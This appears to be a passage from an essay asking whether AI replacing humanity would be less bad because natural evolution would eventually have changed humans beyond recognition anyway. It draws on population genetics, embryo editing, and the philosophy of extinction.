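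Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, found that brains grew gradually relative to body size within individual species, and faster in later species than in earlier ones. They therefore disagree with the idea that brains grew in short bursts separated by stasis. They analysed 285 skulls, and repeated the analysis with 1,000 versions of the family tree and of the uncertain dates and body weights. They think the pattern fits a feedback loop in which larger brains made more culture or language possible, which in turn favoured still larger brains. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* also reports accelerating growth relative to body size. However, Gingerich's *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that the long periods without growth are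 hard to reconcile with a steady process inside each species. The two sides are partly measuring different things, since Gingerich did not adjust for body size.

If Püschel and colleagues are right, the average vertebrate is a poor guide to humans, because change in our lineage accumulated within a single species. But brain growth was not inevitable even among our close relatives. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives a brain volume of only 465 to 610 cubic centimetres for *Homo naledi*, which lived in southern Africa at the same time as the large-brained Neanderthals. We also cannot extrapolate the trend very far, because another ten million years of growth at the same rate would give people brains of 90 litres.

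### What drift would do to human DNA

Chance would change human DNA even without selection. The speed of this drift depends on the effective population size, *N*ₑ, which is the size of an idealised population that would drift as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, everyone mates at random and has the same chance of leaving children. *N*ₑ is usually far below the number of people alive. For humans, it was only about 10,000 over most of the past million years, partly because periods with few people have a lasting effect on it.

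Most new neutral alleles, which neither help nor harm their carriers, soon disappear. The few that spread to everyone take about 4*N*ₑ generations on average, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size. With an *N*ₑ of 10,000, that is 40,000 generations, or a little over 1.1 million years at 29 years per generation. With an *N*ₑ of a billion, Lynch's estimate for today, it is 116 billion years, more than eight times the age of the universe. In a population as large as ours, a new neutral allele therefore has no real prospect of spreading to everyone.

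Mutations still build up along each line of descent, however large the population is. A copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion letters of DNA, and each letter has a chance of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ of mutating in each generation, so the copy gains about 37 new mutations per generation. Over the 34,500 generations between someone alive today and a descendant living a million years from now, that adds up to roughly 1.3 million.

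In the long run, neutral changes also spread through a whole species at this rate. A population of *N* people has 2*N* copies of the genome, so 2*N*μ new mutations appear at a given letter each generation, where μ is the mutation rate. Each has a 1/(2*N*) chance of eventually spreading to everyone. Multiplying the two cancels out the population size and leaves μ. A larger population produces more mutations, but each one is less likely to spread to everyone and takes longer if it does.

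Humans and chimpanzees differ at about 35 million single letters of DNA, so 1.3 million changes over a million years would be about 4% of that gap. But the number of differing letters is a poor guide to how strange our descendants would seem to us. Two copies of the genome from unrelated people today already differ at about three million letters, and those people easily recognise each other as human.

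These counts are a poor guide to how much bodies or minds would change, because most of our DNA has little or no known effect on either. The calculation also assumes neutral changes, meaning ones that make no difference to survival or reproduction. A few mutations in genes that control growth could alter a body a great deal. A lineage can also collect mutations for millions of years while selection keeps its form much the same, as Pagel and colleagues found for body size.

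### Isolation and new species

Humans would change faster and could split into several species if small groups lived apart for a long time. The founders of a small group carry only some of the original population's alleles, genetic drift is strong while the group is small, and a new environment favours different traits.

*Homo floresiensis* may show how far this can go. It lived on the Indonesian island of Flores between about 100,000 and 50,000 years ago, was around a metre tall and had a brain of some 430 cubic centimetres, less than a third the size of ours. Researchers still disagree about whether its ancestors shrank on the island or were already small when they arrived.

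Nothing like that can easily happen on Earth now, because people move and have children together. A standard formula for groups that exchange migrants gives the share of neutral genetic variation that lies between the groups as

*F* = 1 / (4*Nm* + 1)

where *N* is the effective size of each group and *m* is the fraction of it that arrives from outside in each generation, so *Nm* is the number of migrants. One migrant per generation is enough to keep the share down to 20%. A hundred migrants bring it down to 0.25%. Far more people than that now move between continents in every generation. Strong selection can keep a few alleles different in different places despite migration, but it would have to act on a great many genes at once to produce separate species.

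For this reason, the Rice University biologist Scott Solomon once thought humanity was unlikely to split, according to RealClearWire's *Human Evolution* (2026). He now thinks the chances are much higher because wealthy backers are trying to settle other planets. In The Planetary Society's *Book Club Edition* (2026), an interview about his book *Becoming Martian* (2026), Solomon says that evolutionary change "should be the default expectation" for people living away from Earth. Gravity on Mars is about a third of Earth's, which creates new selection pressures, and extra radiation could raise the mutation rate. He told Pérez, in *Biologist Scott Solomon on "Becoming Martian"*, that Martians might become shorter. They might also evolve bigger heads if weak bones made caesarean births routine, because babies' heads would no longer have to fit through the birth canal.

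Estimates of how long this would take vary widely. RealClearWire reports that settlers who stopped having children with people from Earth might no longer count as human after ten generations. The summary of Solomon's interview on The Space Show (2026) makes the weaker claim that "significant changes" could occur in that time. Solomon's earlier estimate, reported in International Business Times' *Life In The Universe?*, was a few hundred generations, or perhaps 6,000 years.

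Ten generations is 290 years, and a new species is very unlikely to evolve in that time. Solomon's article *The Martians Are Coming*, in Nautilus, mentions a spaceship carrying 100 colonists. If the effective population stayed at 100, drift would typically change the frequency of an allele that started at 50% by about 11 percentage points in ten generations. With the 10,000 carefully chosen settlers Solomon discusses in the Planetary Society interview, the change would be about one point. For selection to take an allele from 1% to 99% in ten generations, each copy would have to leave about two and a half times as many descendants as each copy of the rival allele, every generation.

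Selection is occasionally very strong. Solomon describes how poachers killed so many tusked elephants during Mozambique's civil war that females with a mutation for tusklessness became unusually common. But the mutation existed before the war. A Mars colony that lost people at the rate poachers killed those elephants would probably fail or return to Earth.

Small groups in canoes settled the Pacific islands, as Solomon notes, and their descendants did not become a new species, although moving to the islands was a far smaller change than moving to Mars would be. Neanderthals and the ancestors of modern humans lived mostly apart for around half a million years and still had children together. Martians might become a separate species sooner if they couldn't visit Earth, and Solomon worries that they would have no immunity to its diseases. He also stresses that nobody knows whether humans can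 have healthy children on Mars.

A Mars settlement doesn't support the first premise, which is about a future without new technology. Existing ships and aircraft keep people mixing, so a long separation would be plausible in that future only if civilisation broke down so badly that whole regions lost contact for many thousands of years.

### Ten thousand, one million and ten million years

The claim that humans would evolve "beyond recognition" is not justified over 10,000 years, or about 345 generations. Selection has changed the frequencies of many alleles over a similar recent period, but people are still plainly human. If the brain followed Gingerich's long-term trend, it would grow by about six cubic centimetres. Customs and beliefs could change enormously in that time, but that would be cultural evolution.

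We can estimate how much humans might change in a million years by looking back the same distance. On Gingerich's trend line, our ancestors' brains a million years ago were about 930 cubic centimetres, two thirds of today's size. These ancestors walked upright and made stone tools, and a person who met them would probably see them as some kind of human, though a strange one. Brains in that lineage were also growing unusually fast. De Lisle and colleagues use an estimate from earlier studies that a modest but lasting shift in body size occurs about once every ten million years on average, which gives a chance of roughly 10% in any one million. Humans would probably be noticeably different after a million years, and biologists might well give them another name. They could become unrecognisable, particularly after a collapse and a long separation, but that isn't certain.

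Any descendants we have in ten million years could justifiably be called unrecognisable. Ten million years ago our ancestors were apes that had not yet split from the ancestors of chimpanzees. At the same average wait, the chance of at least one lasting shift in size over ten million years is about 63%, and many other traits could also shift. Solomon points out that every species alive today has changed during its existence.

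The first premise also requires that humans still have descendants in a million years, which is the harder condition to meet. According to Oregon State University, species rarely last longer than one to ten million years before they die out or become something else. If a species lasts a million years on average, as mammal species typically do, and its risk of ending stays constant, it has a 37% chance of reaching a million years and about one chance in 22,000 of reaching ten million. Humans may do better, since they live on every continent and can foresee some dangers. But the fossil record gives no reason to assume that a species that disappears has left changed descendants.

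## Does it matter that the change would have come anyway?

How much AI would take from humanity depends on what humanity would otherwise have had. The future we use for that comparison is the baseline, and "without AI" could mean at least four different ones:

| Future without AI | What would change people | How long people would stay recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Technology stays frozen | Natural selection and genetic drift | Perhaps a million years, probably not ten million |
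| Culture and biotechnology continue | Learning, new ways of life, embryo screening, gene editing | Perhaps only centuries |
| People steer their own evolution | Shared decisions about what to keep and what to alter | As long as they choose |
| Humans die out naturally | Disease, climate or an asteroid | About a million years for a typical mammal species, then nobody |

The argument from evolution assumes frozen technology, but no date for the freeze gives a more natural future than any other. Humans have never lived without technology, at least in the broad sense of *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009), which includes any useful know-how that people pass on through culture, even language. If we keep the old inventions and rule out only new ones, the result depends on the date. A freeze before farming would have left no wheat growers for the coeliac allele to spread among. After a freeze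 in 1700, before there was a vaccine, smallpox deaths would have driven much of natural selection, while after a freeze today selection would act mainly through differences in family size.

People would also have to keep the freeze going. Bostrom thinks it implausible that the human condition will stay as it is, because change is now unusually fast and a halt would break several long trends. His "technological completion conjecture" is that if research never effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture may be false, but a million years without new technology would probably require a permanent collapse of civilisation, and Bostrom finds it hard to think of one that humans would survive.

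Natural extinction is also unlikely to come soon, according to Bostrom, because humans have survived volcanic eruptions and meteor impacts for tens of thousands of years. He expects the greatest risks to come from human activity. If so, the most realistic future without AI is one in which culture and biotechnology continue. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith remarks in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* that even "futures without AI" is not an especially clear-cut category.

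### Embryo screening and gene editing in 2026

Parents can already use polygenic scores to choose between embryos. The start-up Nucleus Genomics says it can screen for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict traits such as height and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional bodies have called such companies' promises premature and reckless. Clinics do not offer such screening as standard care, according to the review *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*.

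Screening is also weak, because a couple has few embryos to choose from and they are all siblings. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* compared choosing embryos by a breast-cancer score with the usual grading of embryo quality. The selected embryos typically differed by only 10 to 12 points in score ranking. Some embryos also never lead to a birth. *PEStimate*, an app that predicts screening results, allows for this and estimates smaller benefits than earlier models did. To change a trait by one standard deviation, a couple would need tens of thousands of embryos, according to calculations cited in *Heritable polygenic editing* (Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues, 2025), but a round of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) yields perhaps 10 to 20 eggs.

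Editing an embryo's DNA could do far more. This is called germline editing when the changes also reach the future child's eggs or sperm, so that descendants can inherit them. Visscher and colleagues modelled the effect of editing the ten variants with the largest effects on a disease. In their model, the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's disease would fall from 5% to under 0.6%, and the risk of type 2 diabetes from 10% to 0.2%. They think editing tens or hundreds of variants at once might become technically possible in about 30 years.

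Their model assumes that geneticists know which variants cause a disease, but most of the time they don't yet. If the top two variants for coronary artery disease turned out to be the wrong ones, a 32-fold reduction in risk would shrink to less than tenfold. Many variants also affect several traits, so an edit that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another.

Nobody can yet edit embryos safely enough to start a pregnancy. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui started one anyway, announced the birth of twins in 2018, and went to prison for it. One obstacle, explained in Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026), is that editing may change some of an embryo's cells and miss others. Doctors can safely test only a few cells, so they may not detect the errors. A 2026 preprint reported fairly efficient corrections to two genes in human embryos using base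 editing, which swaps single letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. But the Center for Genetics and Society quotes the preprint's closing judgment that clinical use is "premature".

Companies are still working toward using embryo editing in the clinic. Preventive has raised about $30 million, according to Business Standard (2025), and *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that Origin Genomics wants to show that the benefits of editing outweigh its risks. In the United States, a clause that Congress adds to spending bills every year stops regulators from considering trials with edited embryos. According to Undark, the fertility specialist Paula Amato, who now advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology would be ready for clinical use in three to five years, but three professional societies estimated that research into the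 risks would take "much more than a decade".

The medical need for editing is small, because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already avoid it by screening. One analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, also cited by Undark, estimated that editing could benefit fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. So companies may look to enhancement for a market. The three societies warned that a new branch of human evolution might emerge if only a privileged few could enhance their children.

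Even limited gene editing could outpace natural selection. If 1% of people had the five edits that, in the model, lower LDL ("bad") cholesterol by five standard deviations, the population average would fall by 0.05 standard deviations. In Iceland, selection lowered the education score by about 0.03 standard deviations per generation. If everyone had ten edits for blood pressure, the average would fall by about one standard deviation in one generation, while in ancient West Eurasia the score for body fat took 10,000 years to fall that far. These comparisons give only a rough idea of speed, because the traits differ and a score isn't the same as a trait.

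Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-founded a nonprofit that promotes human genetic engineering, told Undark that AI is "pretty likely to completely destroy the world" and that a more intelligent next generation might help to prevent this. But children conceived now won't be adults until the mid-2040s, which may be too late.

### Killing someone who would have died later

No court accepts, as a defence to murder, that the victim would have died eventually. In *A good exit*, a paper on how our species should end, Handfield says death is bad for us when it deprives us of enough good things that we would otherwise have gone on to enjoy. The size of the loss therefore depends on the baseline. A healthy 20-year-old who is shot dead might lose sixty years of life, while someone with an hour to live would lose an hour.

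Killing someone who would have died anyway is still murder, whether that death was near or far off. The fact that the person was going to die can make the loss smaller, but it makes the loss much smaller only if the death was close. Evolution will hardly change humanity within this century, so if AI ended humanity in that time, the fact that we would have evolved anyway would not make the loss much smaller.

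An act may be harmful even if something else would soon have caused the same result. Suppose two assassins aim at the same person, and the second will fire if the first does not. The first assassin's shot makes almost no difference to how long the victim lives, but people would still say it harmed the victim. The natural comparison is with a world where neither shoots. Similarly, if undirected evolution would destroy what people value, that may be a reason to oppose both evolution and AI.

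Handfield applies the same reasoning to species. A species that avoids extinction now will still go extinct later, because the stars will eventually burn out. But while a murder victim loses their own future, it is much less clear that anyone loses the years cut off by humanity's early extinction, because most of the people who would have lived in those years will never exist.

### Lenman on the timing of extinction

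Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, argues that the timing of humanity's extinction doesn't matter from an impersonal standpoint, one that gives no special weight to anyone's own time or projects. The last generation will see its projects cut short and have nobody to hand them on to, but some generation has to suffer this whenever the end comes. If Lenman is right, the inference from "it would happen anyway" to "it is less bad" looks much stronger, at least for a painless ending.

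An obvious objection is that humanity is still young, and that dying young is worse. Lenman replies, in a passage quoted by Handfield, that our species has no childhood or old age in that sense. Whether today will seem like its childhood or its old age depends on how much longer humans last. The timing would matter if history had a goal that it would be tragic to miss, but Lenman thinks very few people now believe it has one.

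Lenman still thinks the present generation has a good reason not to want to be the last. He compares people's dismay at the prospect of extinction with that of a couple who had planned to have children and find that they can't. People want successors who will remember them and carry on their work, and Lenman considers this a reasonable part of an ethical life. So even if we accept his whole argument, people today have reason to resist being replaced by AI in fifty years.

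Handfield argues that these personal reasons don't cancel out across generations. If humanity lasts one generation longer, the people who would have been last are better off, because someone continues their projects. The new last generation now suffers the misfortune instead, but it would not have existed otherwise, so the delay has not made it worse off. Handfield expresses this in a simple model, in which the wellbeing of generation *i* is

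*w*ᵢ(*n*) = *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ(*n*)

where *p*ᵢ is what the generation produces and enjoys itself, *n* is the total number of generations, and *s*ᵢ(*n*) is what it gains from later generations continuing its projects. When later generations do this well, *s*ᵢ rises with *n*. It can also fall, for example if they commit terrible injustices or destroy the art they inherit. Handfield notes that the successors needn't belong to our biological species, provided there is cultural continuity. Similar achievements by unrelated aliens would do nothing for us. An AI that continued human projects might therefore spare the last humans part of this loss, if its connection to them was close enough.

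Another reply to Lenman is that a later extinction allows more people to live good lives. If each good life makes the world better, half a million more years of them would be an enormous gain, even from an impersonal point of view. But many philosophers deny that our reasons to make existing people happy extend to creating happy people, an objection Clifton describes in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?* Many theories that count extra lives as good also have the strange implication that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose members all flourish.

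Even on a theory that counts extra lives as good, Handfield sees no value in a long history as such. He imagines a crowded population that soon dies out and a sparse one that lasts far longer, with the same number of equally good lives in each, and finds no reason to prefer either. Impartial reasons could even favour extinction if the end of the Sun's life, about five billion years from now, meant that every future life was bound to be wretched. The last generation might still want successors. Stoner (2024) argues in *Against the Supposed Obligation to Prolong the Human Species* that a preference for earlier extinction needn't be incoherent or misanthropic. But these points give no reason to end humanity while its future could still be good.

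*Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops a different reason to care about timing, which goes back to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett. Humanity has important work under way, and it would be a shame to stop before getting much further. Knutzen's main example is science. Within a few centuries, people went from discovering cells to reading the human genome, and there is no sign that they have run out of things to learn. This argument doesn't require history to have a fixed goal, so it may avoid Lenman's objection. It would count heavily against an ending in fifty years and less against one in 500,000 years, when people might have finished much more of the work. However, an AI that carried on the science might finish some of it too.

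Trisel (2004), in *Human extinction and the value of our efforts*, argues instead that the significance of human efforts doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts. *Why Prevent Human Extinction?* objects to valuing humanity's existence for its own sake, on top of the welfare of future people. If both are right, the case for delaying extinction depends mostly on the good lives that would otherwise never be lived.

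People who welcome AI because it would fill the future with better minds therefore can't easily use Lenman's argument. If it doesn't matter impersonally whether there are another 500,000 years of good human lives, they need to explain why it matters whether there are good AI lives.

### Fifty years against half a million

How much it matters that the change would have come anyway depends on the period we consider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that natural change would end everything we value after 500,000 years, that AI would end it after 50, and that each year until then is equally good. AI would then cost humanity 499,950 of those 500,000 years, or 99.99% of what it had left, so the fact that the end was coming anyway would make almost no difference.

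The loss isn't much smaller if natural change gradually wears away what we value. If that value declined steadily from its full level today to none after 500,000 years, the future would contain the equivalent of 250,000 good years, and change by AI would still eliminate nearly all of them.

But some people fear extinction mainly because the future could be so vast. Suppose they expect a billion good years and blame AI for taking almost all of them. In the example they would be badly wrong, because natural change would have taken most of those years anyway:

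| Period considered | Good years lost without AI | Further years lost through AI | AI's share of the total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 500,000 years | 0 | 499,950 | 100% |
| 1 million years | 500,000 | 499,950 | about 50% |
| 1 billion years | 999.5 million | 499,950 | about 0.05% |

The argument from evolution is strongest over a billion years, when ignoring the baseline would exaggerate the loss through AI about 2,000 times. Suppose a safety measure reduces the chance of this AI disaster by one in a million. It would appear to save an average of 1,000 years of human history if we ignored the baseline, but only about half a year if we included it. Anyone who had used the larger figure to justify a very costly measure would need to reconsider.

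However, the loss from AI is 499,950 years whether we look ahead half a million years or a billion. Looking further ahead only reduces its share of the total. Even the half-year in the safety example amounts to about four billion years of individual life at today's population. People who think losing half a million years of human history would be terrible have no reason to find it less terrible just because evolution would later have caused a far greater loss.

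The argument is even less reassuring about people now alive. Natural evolution changes populations over generations, so it won't turn anyone living today into something else. If AI killed these people, the fact that humans would have evolved anyway wouldn't reduce their loss. Most of them would have died of other causes within a century, but murder victims would also have died eventually, and that doesn't excuse their murder.

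Some philosophers think only harm to existing people counts. In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) takes a contractualist view, on which an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that extinction can be wrong because it causes existing people pain, death or psychological trauma, but not because it prevents future people from being born or ends civilisation. On this view, it hardly matters that humans would have evolved anyway in the distant future. But contractualists would have much less to object to if the replacement were gentle, with people freely having fewer children and living out their lives in comfort.

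Many people think extinction would be worse than that. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will outlive them. For people who care about this, the date of the natural ending matters, and losing half a million years would be a great loss.

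### What nature does and what people choose

The argument from evolution compares how two futures turn out, so it leaves out whether anyone has acted wrongly in bringing them about. Nobody is to blame for the deaths in an earthquake, but someone who kills the same number of people with a bomb has wronged them. Similarly, if a company knowingly built machines that would replace humanity, people could hold it responsible, which they could never do with natural selection.

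Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous choice to die out would wrong the earlier people who gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. If an asteroid wiped out humanity, it might waste the same sacrifices without betraying anyone. People are very unlikely to agree unanimously to be replaced by AI. If a few developers imposed replacement on everyone else, the people then alive would have a much stronger complaint than those earlier generations.

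But we can't tell from a change's source how bad the result is. Whether an asteroid or an AI would kill everyone next year, we have the same reason to want to survive. Choice can also make a change better, since adults may agree to alter themselves but nobody agrees to natural selection.

A change that comes from people's choices may still not be what they want. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Undark that many parents might use embryo editing reluctantly. For example, a parent who has suffered racial discrimination might find it abhorrent to change a future child's skin colour but still feel a duty to do it. If millions of parents gave in to such pressures, humanity could change in a direction that hardly any of them wanted.

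### Would it really have come anyway?

If people could learn to prevent the natural change in the example, it was never bound to happen, and letting it happen would be a choice too. A doctor who leaves a treatable infection alone can't excuse the patient's death by calling it natural. Undark reports that at a 2025 meeting on reproductive technology, the physicist Stephen Hsu said future historians would see the meeting as part of the moment when humans "seized control of their own evolution". That claim was premature, but people in the example would have 500,000 years to gain such control.

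Even a small chance that people would have learned to preserve what they value changes the billion-year calculation a great deal. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that they would have preserved it for the whole billion years, and that otherwise they would have lost it after 500,000 years, as before. The future without AI then contains about 1.5 million good years on average, three times as many as when the loss was certain. With a 10% chance, it contains about 100 million.

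To keep the original result, a defender of the argument has to put the chance that steering succeeds well below one in 2,000, because even a one-in-2,000 chance adds as many years, on average, as the natural future contained. There are good reasons to doubt steering, since it might take worldwide cooperation for longer than any institution has lasted, and it could also preserve bad values. But it is hard to see how anyone could be so sure that people would fail to manage it over half a million years.

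Carlsmith draws the opposite conclusion about values, arguing that if the future would become worthless by our standards even without AI, people who care about it have a reason to steer it more.

AI may also be coming anyway. If Bostrom's conjecture is right and research continues, people will eventually be able to build very powerful AI even if they hold back now, so the realistic alternative to AI in the 2030s might be AI in 2100. If the later AI would end humanity just as surely, the delay would gain only about seventy years. That is very little compared with 500,000 years, but it is as many more years as most people now alive can hope to live. If people used the time to make AI safe, they could save the whole 500,000 years, and perhaps much more. Bostrom adds that gaining a capability doesn't mean people will use it in any particular way, or at all.

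## Would evolution left alone keep what people value?

The second premise, that natural change would be no catastrophe, depends on what our descendants would be like. If they could no longer love anyone or enjoy anything, it would be no comfort that AI would only bring about something similar. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how life could keep evolving towards greater complexity and intelligence while everything people care about disappears.

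### Why past progress promises little

Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, named after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*. Evolution has led from microbes to conscious beings who can reason, and technology has since brought longer lives and far more knowledge. On this view, that record is a good reason to trust that further evolution will also go well.

One of his objections is that the record may be due to luck. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life begins, it dies out before anyone can wonder about its origins. People on the remaining 0.1% would look back on an unbroken series of successes, just as we do. They would see the same thing if life nearly always succeeded, so we can't tell from the record which is true. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Bostrom thinks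 getting around it would take a much closer study of evolutionary history.

The objection works better for the origin of intelligent life than for the improvements of the past few centuries. For most of history, people wondered about their origins without having vaccines or long lives, so not every observer was bound to see those improvements.

But Bostrom also argues that a trend can end even if it was nearly inevitable until now. Average incomes have risen because economies have grown faster than populations. That depends on people wanting fewer children than they could support, and on children taking many years to grow up. If either changed, incomes could fall back towards subsistence. In his later paper on humanity's future, Bostrom advises against calling the growth of technological ability "progress", because the word implies that things are getting better.

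### Mindless outsourcers and joyless workers

Bostrom's two scenarios involve mind uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a brain in enough detail to run the same mind on a computer. In the first scenario, uploaded people make many copies of themselves. Engineers learn to separate minds into modules, such as one for arithmetic and one for language, and to connect modules from different minds. An upload that rents arithmetic only when it needs it is more efficient than one that always maintains the ability. The same is true of language, and eventually of deciding how to run one's life. Uploads who insist on doing these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, lose out to the rest over time.

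There may eventually be no conscious beings left. Bostrom compares the resulting systems to companies and states, which most people value only for what they do for the people in them. An economy of such systems could be rich and inventive with nobody there to benefit. In his view, the catastrophe would be that none of the machines was conscious. He doesn't object to machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no fundamental moral difference between a mind that runs on neurons and one that runs on silicon. He grants that the most efficient minds might be roughly human-like, because modules may have to fit each other closely, but he sees no reason to be confident of it.

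In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but lose most of what makes life worth living. Bostrom lists humour, love, games, art, friendship and parenting among the things people enjoy for their own sake. A taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. In a future economy, the fittest might be those who do repetitive work without a break and want nothing else.

Bostrom argues only that nobody has good grounds for ruling out either scenario, not that either will happen. Robin Hanson is more optimistic about our distant descendants.

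### Why play and art might not survive

Bostrom expects human desires to change because they no longer match the conditions people live in, a mismatch he calls an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks whenever he could, but hardly anyone does. People instead evolved to want sex and to care for children. These desires once led reliably to descendants, but contraception has weakened that link.

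Uploads could end it abruptly, because they could copy themselves at once and the copies would need no childhood. If their numbers doubled every week, one upload would become more than a billion in 30 weeks. No economy could grow that fast, so unless something limited copying, each upload's income would fall to roughly what it cost to run one.

Our Stone Age ancestors did many things like dancing, joking and making up poetry, so disequilibrium doesn't explain why people do them. One evolutionary explanation is costly display. Only a healthy peacock can support a huge tail, so the tail is reliable evidence of health, and a good joke or song may be similar evidence of a good brain. If future beings still needed to impress each other, art and play might survive for the same reason.

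Bostrom is sceptical. Many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads wouldn't need to mate. They might also be able to prove their qualities using fewer resources. Lenders already rely more on bank statements than on a customer's Rolex, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly. And some displays aren't worth preserving, such as the Kwakiutl potlatch ceremonies, at which rival chiefs publicly destroyed vast amounts of wealth.

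Bostrom calls beings who stay conscious and keep such interests "eudaemonic agents." They could lose their resources to more efficient competitors and die out, or they could survive without declining in number while their share of the world's wealth and population kept shrinking.

Such a decline could occur between two countries that start equally rich if one spends freely on leisure and art and grows by 2% a year, while the other spends only on growth and grows by 3%. After 200 years, the first country would be about 52 times as rich as it was at the start, but its share of their combined wealth would have fallen from a half to an eighth.

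Bostrom would count an ever-shrinking share for eudaemonic agents as a disaster even if they never died out, because their competitors would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more worthwhile lives. This judgement depends on counting lives that never begin as a loss, which many philosophers reject. People who want only some good human lives to continue could accept the outcome, provided the richer competitors never seized what the eudaemonic agents still had.

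### Steering evolution with a singleton

If evolution is heading somewhere terrible, people could try to prevent unconscious or joyless variants from appearing. Bostrom thinks this would fail. Careful checks could catch copying errors, but learning, growing up and combining modules in new ways would still produce unexpected variants. To prevent those, a society might have to ban all experimentation, and he rejects such a static world. It is also too late to keep such variants out of the population, since some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if that increased their numbers.

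He prefers to change which traits lead to reproductive success. Laws and customs already influence this. A government could, for example, tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that remain conscious and enjoy themselves.

Bostrom doubts that a free market alone would protect eudaemonic agents. More productive agents might take their property, by force or by influencing the law. The eudaemonic agents or their offspring might also come to want other things. And even if millions of people wanted eudaemonic agents to exist in the distant future, each might leave it to the others to pay.

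But a country that taxed its most productive members to fund the subsidies would fall behind rivals that didn't, and it might drop the policy once it foresaw this. Bostrom therefore concludes that only a singleton, a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control evolution in the long run. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a moral code that ensures its own enforcement. Because it would have no outside competitors, it could sustain policies that reduce output.

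This argument assumes that richer powers eventually overwhelm poorer ones or make them irrelevant. If defence were always much easier than attack, a slower-growing country might keep its way of life indefinitely without a singleton, though its share of the world's wealth would still shrink. Bostrom also acknowledges that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent, and he leaves open whether anyone should work towards one now.

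### What biology alone would do

Bostrom's two scenarios depend on uploaded minds, and the outsourcing scenario also assumes progress in AI, so they don't show that biological evolution alone would turn out badly. If technology stopped advancing, nobody could copy a mind or rent out its language module. The scenarios are better evidence about the future AI might bring, and they hardly make that future more reassuring.

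Bostrom's own prediction for a world with frozen technology is much milder. He thinks people would probably evolve a direct desire for reproductive success or a strong instinctive aversion to birth control, unless cultural evolution produced similar attitudes first. As an example of a culture that favours large families, he cites the Hutterites, a Christian sect opposed to birth control. He says the average Hutterite woman gives birth to nine children.

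Such a change could happen quickly by evolutionary standards. Suppose 1% of people had an inherited desire for children that gave them 10% more surviving children than everyone else, and they always passed it on. People with this desire would make up half the population after about 48 generations, or 1,400 years. Real inheritance is much less simple, but the falling age of mothers in the historical Canadian population suggests that selection on fertility can be fast.

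Many women would start families earlier and have more children, with less time for education and other work. Couples who wanted one child or none would become rare. If every couple raised four children, the population would double each generation, and today's eight billion people would become eight trillion in 290 years. Without advances in technology, the world couldn't feed that many people. Long before then, hunger and disease would limit the population, most people would be poor, and selection would again depend heavily on which children survived.

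That would be a great loss, but much of what Bostrom values could survive it. Parenting is on his list. Our ancestors lived close to subsistence for most of their history and still danced and joked. People would also go on choosing mates, so his point that uploads wouldn't need to attract mates wouldn't apply. A lot would depend on which desire evolved. People who longed to bring up children would probably love them, but people who cared only about their number of descendants might prefer to donate sperm or eggs and leave the parenting to others.

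Biological evolution could do more damage than this. Bostrom sets aside futures in which life becomes less complex, but without new technology those may be the greater danger. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe write in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (2021) that the human brain is 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. If large brains stopped helping people to survive and reproduce, selection could shrink them. This may already have happened to *Homo floresiensis*, if its ancestors were larger-brained people who became small on their island. We can't tell whether our own descendants' brains would shrink over a million years.

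### Leaving genes alone also changes them

Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, criticise the natural course of evolution without relying on uploads. They compare intentional genetic modification, such as gene editing, with unintentional genetic modification, which is the change evolution produces when nobody intervenes. If we decide to leave human genes alone, we are choosing to let evolution change them.

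*The case for biotechnological exceptionalism* discusses one of Buchanan's examples, vitamin C. About forty million years ago, a random mutation removed our ancestors' ability to make it, so people whose diet lacks it get scurvy. People would be outraged if a laboratory did the same to everyone today.

Natural selection also does little to protect people's welfare once they have finished having children. Harm at that age hardly affects how many descendants they leave, though it matters somewhat when grandparents help raise their grandchildren. In the simple model of selection, a hypothetical allele that gave each copy a 1% reproductive advantage but caused dementia at 75 would go from a frequency of 1% to 99% in about 920 generations, or 27,000 years. A milder real case is the ε4 allele of the apolipoprotein E gene, which Bostrom and colleagues report makes childhood diarrhoea less common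 but raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. The coeliac allele also spread despite the illness it causes.

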